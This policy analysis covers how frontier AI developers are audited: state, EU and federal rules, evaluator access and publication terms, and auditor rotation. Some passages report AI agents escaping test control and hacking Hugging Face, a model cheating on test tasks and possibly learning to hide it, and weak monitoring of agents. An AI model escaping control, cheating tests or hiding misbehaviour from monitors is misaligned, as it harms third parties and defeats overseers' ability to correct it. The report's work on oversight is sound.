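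The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), set minimum standards for audits carried out under any state law. The registry would matter more to frontier developers if California later required them to be audited.

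California will therefore approve verifiers, but no frontier developer will have to use one. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors without approving them first. A developer could choose a California-certified verifier for its Illinois audit, and the certification would help it defend that choice if the attorney general questioned the auditor's competence.

California's officials will have to decide what independence means in awkward cases. The same article reports that when METR investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models. The credits were worth more than the lowest cost estimate for an entire level 1 audit, but they probably gave METR no stake in OpenAI's success, since METR could only use them to run models. Still, an evaluator that cannot afford to work without such help depends on the developer's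 goodwill. Requiring developers to provide the necessary credits to any qualified auditor would reduce that dependence.

### The European Union can commission its own evaluation

The EU AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their failures or misuse could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Developers need their own safety skills for some of this work, but could hire others to do much of it.

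Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so a developer might never meet these experts.

The requirement for routine outside testing comes instead from the EU's Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary and can help a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that signs must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its models for systemic risk, and it chooses those evaluators itself. It must give the Commission's AI Office any available reports from them, or justify having used no outside evaluators.

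A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. This spares the company from repeating expensive tests after a minor update, but the company makes the initial judgement that the models are similar enough. The second is when it has searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few groups can test for some hazards, so companies could use this exception often. The AI Office could reasonably ask how early the company began looking, how much time it offered evaluators and whether it turned any down.

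The code also demands more than the American laws do of a company's internal organisation. Signatories must say who oversees systemic risk, who manages it and who checks that these arrangements work. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. The code sets no headcount, and what counts as enough is a matter of judgement. Even so, a company that hired excellent outside evaluators but had nobody inside who could understand their results would find it hard to argue that it had done enough.

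### A federal bill would license the verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to get a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The wording of this requirement is very close to the Illinois Act's. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards are good enough.

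Under the bill, "good enough" would mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a licensed verifier could therefore object to a company's rules as inadequate even if the company followed them perfectly. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research, for instance, against a small chance of mass death, so two competent verifiers could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. The bill would leave much of the method to each verifier, subject to federal regulations and approval of the verifier's plan.

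The bill discourages leniency better than licensing usually does. If a verifier approved a model whose safeguards later proved inadequate, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses. Losing the licence would matter all the more because the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But the rule could also lead a nervous verifier to list every conceivable fault, leaving the company's engineers to work out which recommendations matter.

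The bill would require more follow-up than the state laws do. A very large developer would have 14 days after each report to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough, and the developer would have to report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the original report. This could make the company better at fixing the problems that audits find. But 14 days leaves little time to investigate a difficult fault, so staff might adopt whatever the verifier suggested, and the verifier would then be judging its own advice.

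The bill's provisions on audits and assessments, like those in the state laws, do not require a developer to train staff or take over any of the verifier's work. The bill does allow for the shortage of verifiers by delaying the duty to hire one until at least a year after the government first licenses an organisation with room for a client. A federal watchdog would also report each year on how many licensed bodies exist and how much work they can take.

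LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. It has sponsors from both parties, but it will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), but that may not help the bill. When its authors released a broader draft in June, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), although two Democrats supported it.

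### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match him. Anthropic's deal with Accenture and OpenAI's four-group pilot followed. No law required either company to make its pledge, and each can narrow or end the work within the terms of its contracts.

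Embedded evaluators could still learn things that an annual auditor would miss. An Illinois auditor might find that a company had signed off every item on its release checklist. Someone working beside the safety team might also see a manager press a tester to sign off the last item the evening before a launch. But to meet the Illinois requirement, an embedded evaluator would have to satisfy the Act's rules on competence and financial interest, then report on everything the Act lists, including the company's internal controls.

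On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, but has no means of enforcement. The board committee is the most useful part for building safety capacity inside a company, because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch too soon. How useful it is depends on details each company can choose. A committee that meets twice a year to hear a presentation from management would have much less effect than one whose members can question the safety team without management present and delay a release.

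A company can also get into legal trouble over a promise that it had no duty to make. The Illinois Act bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a company announces that its embedded evaluators have almost the same access as employees, but keeps them away from its most dangerous model. The attorney general might argue that the announcement was misleading, even though no law required the company to let the evaluators in.

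### California's suit against OpenAI

California is suing OpenAI, partly over its safety assurances. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the case on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI told the public it kept such tests under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state still has to prove these allegations.

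If the allegations are true, the failure was the kind that internal safety capacity should prevent. Outside auditors might have noticed that the monitoring was weak, but an annual audit is far too slow to stop an attack in progress. Somebody at OpenAI needed to see the alarms and stop the agents while the attack was happening. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

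Neither the complaint's title nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a court-appointed monitor, an outsider who checks that a company makes the changes a court has ordered. The article reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. The phrase "other equitable relief" in the complaint's title is broad enough that a court could perhaps still appoint a monitor, and the two sides could also agree on one in a settlement. A judge who ordered OpenAI to improve its monitoring would need some way to check whether it had.

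OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If that dispute continues, the state will have a stronger reason to ask for someone inside the company who reports to the court.

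### What one developer must arrange

Suppose a developer earned $600 million last year, has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and sells it in Illinois, California and the EU. It has also signed the EU Code of Practice. At the end of November 2026, its calendar looks like this:

- **Already due:** The developer must have a published safety framework under California's SB 53 and meet the EU's rules on testing, safety and security. Before it releases another new model in the EU, it needs outside evaluators or a good case for one of the code's two exceptions.
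- **1 January 2027:** It must file a disclosure statement in Illinois and pay its share of the cost of running the law. A missing statement could cost it $1,000 a day. California's voluntary verification law takes effect on the same day, but the developer need not do anything about it.
- **2 August 2027:** If it also sells an older model that it first offered in the EU before August 2025, that model must meet the AI Act's rules by this date.
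- **1 January 2028:** The Illinois duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor each year both begin.
- **Within 30 days of receiving each audit report:** The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted report to the Illinois authorities.

The developer should choose its Illinois auditor during 2027. It needs time to check for financial ties and agree on access, and there may be only a few suitable firms. It shouldn't count on picking one from California's approved list, since California's deadline for certifying verifiers is the day the Illinois duty begins.

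The audit will be more useful if it covers several months of work. An auditor who arrived on the first day of 2028 would find almost no record of how the developer had followed its new Illinois framework. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the developer could hire the auditor in January and schedule the main review for the autumn. The developer could also ask for a trial review in 2027 against its California framework, which covers similar topics.

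The Illinois audit won't satisfy the EU code, because checking whether a company follows its rules is different from testing what its models can do. The developer may need two outside groups, or one that can do both. It will also need an employee who can organise the records, explain past decisions to the auditors and act on what they find. That person should start well before 2028 and have enough authority to get answers from the product team.

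## Agreeing on access, staff contact and publication

A developer and its chosen auditor have to agree on what the auditor may see, which employees it may question and what it may publish. The industry has no standard contract, so the terms varied widely in 2026. METR alone worked under at least five sets of terms, from reading a single document to having desks and laptops inside Anthropic.

| Evaluator and subject | Dates and length | People | What they could see | Whom they could speak to | What they could publish |
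|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | February to March | Not given | The companies' most capable internal models and non-public facts about their use | Companies answered a questionnaire | A public report, in May |
| METR: Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | Three weeks early in the year | 1 | Internal monitoring systems | Not given | A public report, in March |
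| METR: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Published 26 June | Not given | The model, through an interface; its written reasoning | Not given | What OpenAI's legal and communications staff approved |
| METR and Redwood: OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August | 2 | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff | A broad summary |
| METR and Redwood: the Hugging Face attack | 29 July to 16 August; six days over three visits | 3 | About 1,300 records of agents' work | Nine researchers | A 91-page report, after redactions |
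| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Announced 18 September | Not given | Undecided when announced | Undecided | Undecided |
| METR at Anthropic | Announced 15 October | 6 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Staff in general | Its own findings, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Announced 15 October | Not given | Enough for a narrow review | Not given | What Anthropic approves |
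| METR: part of Anthropic's August risk report | Published 20 October | 3 | The internal report only | Nobody; a review of the document | A review that Anthropic could veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months from November | 6 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records | Pre-approved staff; others through OpenAI | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | About six weeks; roughly eight more intended in early 2027 | Not given | Selected models; OpenAI's alignment tests and results | Pre-approved researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
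| METR at OpenAI | Agreed 16 November | Not given | Models and records from one large training run | Not given | Findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed 16 November | Not given | Models' inner workings during training | OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Findings as the work proceeds |

Outsiders were working inside AI companies before the September pledges. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic early in the year. Short pre-release tests also continued, and METR's *Featured Research* lists one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

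### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare these terms by looking separately at how much of the model an evaluator can access, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

With black-box access, an evaluator can ask the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can see everything inside the model and train it further.

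Deeper access makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative). Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who can ask 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can see the probability the model gives each word can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information and suits a release much more capable than the last. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. They match these levels to the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. The access levels describe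 what an evaluator receives, not how much confidence the finished audit deserves, which is what Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels cover.

Evaluators need time to design their own tests, find the mistakes in them and run them again. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no time before release to more than 20 business days. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, near the bottom of that range.

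METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AL1. METR (2026) queried the model, including a version without guardrails, through an interface and read its raw reasoning. METR caught the model cheating on test tasks, and OpenAI shared other incidents that its own monitoring had found. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. But a later model that seemed better behaved might only have learned to hide its cheating. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

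Goodfire's project comes closest to AL3 in model access among the November projects, since its researchers study what happens inside the models. Apollo and Transluce should get the substantial information included in AL2, but "access to selected models" could mean anything from asking the models questions to full white-box access.

The access levels were designed for tests of dangerous abilities and do not cover staff contact or publication. They also fit investigations poorly. METR and Redwood, for example, could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack but had more than a thousand detailed records of what its agents did.

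### The Hugging Face investigation

That investigation is the best-documented engagement of the year. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how the visit grew to six days.

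OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search finds agents that did what OpenAI already suspected, but it could miss one that helped with the planning and never touched Hugging Face. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the records, and it invited them back on 5 and 6 August to go through the selection and run more experiments. They still noted gaps in their second report to the company.

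For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the agents' main communication channel. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied on less than a quarter of the records they eventually saw.

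The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. The records were so long that they had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI made the work feasible by raising the investigators' limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. Wijk and colleagues warn that their agents made errors, some of which they probably didn't catch.

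The agreement also limited what the investigators would examine. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training or how OpenAI could address it. The investigators were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

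In a letter to OpenAI in September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and limited the data to one week. The investigators were much more complimentary about OpenAI, but their account is largely consistent with the report. The agreed period lasted 18 days, and almost everything they reviewed came from the last seven. OpenAI had said publicly that similar conduct began in May and that its own systems remained under attack after 13 July, but both were outside the audit's scope.

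### Talking to staff

Auditors can't ask for a record they don't know exists, and employees are often the ones who would mention it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo makes such conversations harder. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's team can talk to employees on a pre-approved list but must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

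Suppose an engineer knows that a manager cut a safety test short to meet a launch date. She isn't on the list, so she can't tell Apollo without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, which helps Apollo reach someone whose name it already knows but doesn't help the engineer. A list can legitimately protect trade secrets and spare staff from repeated interviews. OpenAI could keep those benefits and still let any employee contact Apollo in confidence about a safety problem.

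Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show a disagreement that isn't on a release checklist. Without them, an auditor has to suspect the disagreement and ask the right person about it. But full access would expose private conversations and secrets unrelated to safety, and staff might move awkward discussions elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would be to let auditors search the channels that the safety and launch teams use.

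Even when employees talk, Apollo can't always publish what they tell it. Under terms quoted by the blogger Zvi, Apollo must either establish the information independently or have OpenAI confirm it in a formal attestation. This keeps rumours and misremembered remarks out of the report, but OpenAI could also keep out something that several employees had told Apollo, if Apollo had no other way to establish it. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing, but perhaps not what it was.

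METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the review of OpenAI's monitoring. CNA reports that the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an employee may be less candid about a manager if a colleague is in the room.

Anthropic is more open with METR. It encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. An engineer there could mention the shortened test in an informal conversation.

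### Redactions and vetoes

A veto lets a developer stop a whole report, whereas a right to redact should only let it remove particular details. Anthropic had both rights over METR's October review of part of its risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback did not change their conclusions. METR agreed to this review before it received wider access to Anthropic, and expects different terms in future.

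OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and their review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

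A developer can influence a report without using a veto. After OpenAI gave feedback on the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. This admission is better evidence of pressure than a contract clause, because it comes from the people who felt it.

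The Hugging Face investigators could at least tell readers about redactions. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The public still got a good deal of detail. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the investigators' report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37.

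The public learned much less from the monitoring review. METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

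Apollo has better terms for its current project. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. For example, it could report that a model had tried to get round a safeguard and say that OpenAI had the evidence redacted.

An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February. A public refusal at least prevents the developer from claiming that the evaluator found nothing wrong.

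### The talks over editorial control

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei made his pledge in September, he said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have editorial independence. But two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one person.

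Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms that are new to it while those firms learn how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood did not have the right to disclose this in the monitoring review, whose terms dated from the summer.

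On 15 October Anthropic announced METR's new terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how it builds its models. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted content.

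Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Not all of them will get the same terms as METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

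The evaluators who see the fewest secrets therefore have the least freedom to publish. Fear of leaks can't explain this, because METR could leak far more than SecureBio. Anthropic says new firms need time to learn and to build a relationship. Inexperienced evaluators may well misread a result, but Anthropic could deal with that by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply. A right of approval also makes it hard for a new evaluator to show that it is independent. If Accenture's Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic would have the right to approve the reports of an evaluator it also pays.

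Some disputes over redaction will be hard to resolve even if everyone acts in good faith, because details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to a competitor and also be the best evidence that the training encouraged deception. A neutral third party who could read the disputed passage and rule on it would help, but none of the engagements described here appears to have one. In the evaluators' open letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

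### Evaluators who work for two developers

The companies also worry that an evaluator will carry secrets to a competitor. One of Reuters' sources said the talks had covered barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator who has seen Anthropic's training methods may unintentionally reveal something about them while working at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recognise this risk but think safeguards common in other industries could probably contain it.

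Banning whole organisations from working with competing developers would do more harm than banning individuals from doing so. METR could comply with a ban on individuals by sending different people to each company, but a ban on organisations would force it to stop working with either Anthropic or OpenAI. Exclusive contracts would also worsen the shortage of specialist groups for every other developer.

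Anthropic has separated METR's embedded team from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic also generally withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may work for other companies. But it says it will try to share these details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

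### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Zvi notes that OpenAI's announcement in November mentioned its commitments under the White House Accord but not Altman's promise. He argues that the pilot falls well short of that promise, because the projects are short, the evaluators can't use Slack, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the main subject of an Illinois audit.

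Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's project extremely narrow, though he said the four projects were a reasonable first step. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR had proposed a broad survey and also wanted to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second, broader project on monitoring.

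Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed joined the criticism. All three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, according to Zvi. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mikita Balesni wrote that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that nobody at the company could explain why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

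According to Zvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He does not say whether the dismissals were justified, but he fears they will discourage other staff from being open with evaluators. An employee on Apollo's approved list might now answer an unexpected question as briefly as possible. The three researchers may hold a grudge against OpenAI, but their criticism of the access terms doesn't depend on their word, because Apollo and OpenAI have published many of them.

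OpenAI replied, according to Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. ITPro lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources on offer, depending on what each project needs.

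This is much more than a pre-release tester usually gets, but it isn't employee-like access. Apollo's staff can't ask someone in another team a question without first clearing it with OpenAI, as a new employee could. OpenAI has a point about the lack of standards, but Anthropic had announced much broader terms for METR a month earlier. Mother Jones reports that, for experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally want access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI could adopt that as its target for the next phase.

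But broad access doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six people will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He is right that they can't cover the whole company, but they can choose what to examine and change course when they find something. Apollo can do this only within its four agreed questions.

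### What outsiders can teach

Narrow access also limits how much an evaluator can teach the developer. An evaluator with black-box access can show that a model cheats and give the company examples. The evaluator would need to see the training records and try out changes to suggest which part of the training caused the cheating. If the evaluator can't do this, the company has to work out the causes alone.

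The Hugging Face investigators gave OpenAI a detailed account of what its agents had done. Their questions also led the company to assemble fuller records than it had started with, which may help its staff investigate the next incident. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards worked, the subjects OpenAI's engineers probably had most to learn about.

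The public learned little from the monitoring review, but OpenAI may have learned more. Access to the code can matter more for a company's own learning than the right to publish. The two researchers could read the code and talk to some of the technical staff, so they could look for the cause of each weakness as well as its effects. OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen the safeguards while it was expanding the monitoring system.

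Restrictions on contact determine who inside the company can learn directly from the auditors. If Apollo finds a flaw in how OpenAI detects deception, the people on its approved list can ask how it found the flaw and try the method themselves. An engineer on another team with the same problem may have to wait for the written report, which might leave out the method. The information barrier around METR's team at Anthropic has a similar effect. If the team finds a better way to check for hidden misbehaviour, the METR staff working at OpenAI can't pass it on to OpenAI unless the team is free to publish it.

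## Setting how long an auditor serves

Apollo's six researchers will leave OpenAI after four months, when Apollo's project ends. Outside review of the project's subject will end then too, unless OpenAI agrees to something further. In a longer arrangement, the researchers' postings, the auditor's project and the outside review can end years apart.

There are three periods to distinguish, which are how long the company has a duty to admit auditors, how long the same firm or non-profit does the work, and how long the same person does it. For example, a developer could have a duty to undergo audits for twenty years, use two firms in that time and deal with ten lead auditors.

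How long one auditor serves is a separate question from how long outside audits continue, and confusing the two leads to the wrong remedy. If the evaluators have become too friendly with the safety team, new people can take over without interrupting the review. But if the developer can't test its own models, new evaluators won't change that, and the company could still be unable to do the work after ten years of getting a new auditor every year. The Illinois duty is ongoing and requires an audit every year, whoever performs it, whereas a court-appointed monitor usually serves a fixed term.

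### What a new auditor has to learn

An evaluator new to a developer has to learn which team runs which safeguard, where the training logs are, what the models' internal names mean and who will answer questions candidly. The length of a posting matters because, if we assume this takes six weeks, it uses up a much larger share of a short posting than of a long one.

| Length of posting | Weeks left after learning | Share of the posting |
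|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0 | 0% |
| 17 weeks | 11 | 65% |
| 1 year | 46 | 88% |
| 2 years | 98 | 94% |
| 4 years | 202 | 97% |

A six-week posting ends just as the evaluator becomes useful. Transluce's first phase at OpenAI lasts about six weeks, and Apollo's posting lasts four months, or about 17 weeks. Apollo may need less time to learn because it has worked with OpenAI before, and evaluators can find things while they are still learning. The gain from a longer posting soon shrinks. Extending it from two years to four raises the share of time left after learning by only three percentage points, so learning time is a weak reason to keep the same person beyond a year or two.

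Each new auditor also takes up the engineers' time, because they have to explain their systems again. Auditors would spend 24 weeks learning over four consecutive six-month postings, compared with six weeks in one two-year posting. By the fourth explanation, an engineer may have written a good guide, which would also help new employees, or may be tired of visitors and explain less.

Long service also affects what an evaluator notices. Suppose a release checklist describes a test as optional. Only someone who was there a year ago would remember that the test used to be compulsory. But that person may also have watched the safety team skip it twice without harm, and so not question the third time, when a newcomer would ask why the team was skipping it.

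Accountants have debated for decades whether companies should have to change auditors periodically. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) sets out both sides. Supporters of rotation say that long-serving auditors fall into stale routines, trust their own earlier work too much and can come to feel part of the client's management. They also expect the outgoing auditor to work harder in the final year, because a successor will review that year's work. Opponents reply that a new auditor may miss serious errors while learning the business, and that an auditor who must leave soon has less reason to learn it.

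An embedded evaluator could grow familiar with a company much faster than an accountant does. If an accountant spends eight weeks a year with a client, seven years of service add up to 56 weeks. A full-time embedded evaluator would reach that total in little more than a year, and would also eat lunch with the same people on most working days. Limits borrowed from accountancy are therefore probably too long for embedded evaluators.

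### Changing people without losing what they know

Overlapping terms avoid much of the loss. For example, a team of six could serve two-year terms, with two people leaving every eight months. On the day two newcomers take over, two of their colleagues would have sixteen months' experience and the other two would have eight. If the newcomers arrive six weeks before they take over, they can get to know the company while the team stays at full strength. This would add about 6% to staff costs. To start the cycle, two members of the first team would have to leave after eight months and two after sixteen.

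Newcomers who learn from their predecessors can also pick up their blind spots. If the outgoing evaluator says that the monitoring team is reliable, the newcomer may never check. One remedy is to have each newcomer review a safeguard alone before reading the old team's notes on it. Differences between the two accounts show either what the old team had stopped noticing or what the newcomer hasn't yet understood.

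### What studies of auditors found

Researchers can't directly see how good a past audit was, so they look for signs of its quality in the company's accounts. A common one is abnormal accruals. Accruals are entries for money that hasn't changed hands yet, and many depend on judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will pay their bills. Accruals are abnormal when they are out of line with the company's business, which may mean that managers are manipulating profits and the auditor is letting them.

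Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the term of the auditor-client relationship and the quality of earnings*, compared accruals at companies whose audit firms had served for shorter and longer periods. They allowed for company age, size, cash flow and industry, and for the type of audit firm. Longer service generally went with less extreme accruals, which they took as a sign that long-serving auditors did more to restrain managers. But it's hard to be sure of the cause, because companies with messy accounts may lose auditors more often and so usually have new ones.

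In *Audit partner tenure and audit quality* (2006), Carey and Simnett studied how long individual partners, the senior accountants who lead audits, had served a client, rather than how long the audit firm had. They used Australian data from a period when companies did not have to change partners. Partners who had served for a long time were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. There was also some evidence that their clients' profits were suspiciously close to targets. Carey and Simnett found no link between long service and abnormal accruals, so a study that used only accruals would not have detected the problem.

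Of these measures, the warning that a company may fail is the most similar to an AI auditor's work. Both require the auditor to put in writing an unwelcome judgement about something that hasn't happened yet, while the client argues that it won't.

Factory inspections give more evidence about individuals. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of whether suppliers kept to codes of conduct, covering nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations at a factory when they had been there before. Part of the drop could be real progress, since a factory may have fixed some of its problems by the second visit. But auditors also reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and when the audit team had less training or experience, so what ends up in a report seems to depend partly on who writes it.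 The result for experience is also a reason not to replace an experienced evaluator with a beginner just to get a fresh look.

### What happened when Italy made rotation compulsory

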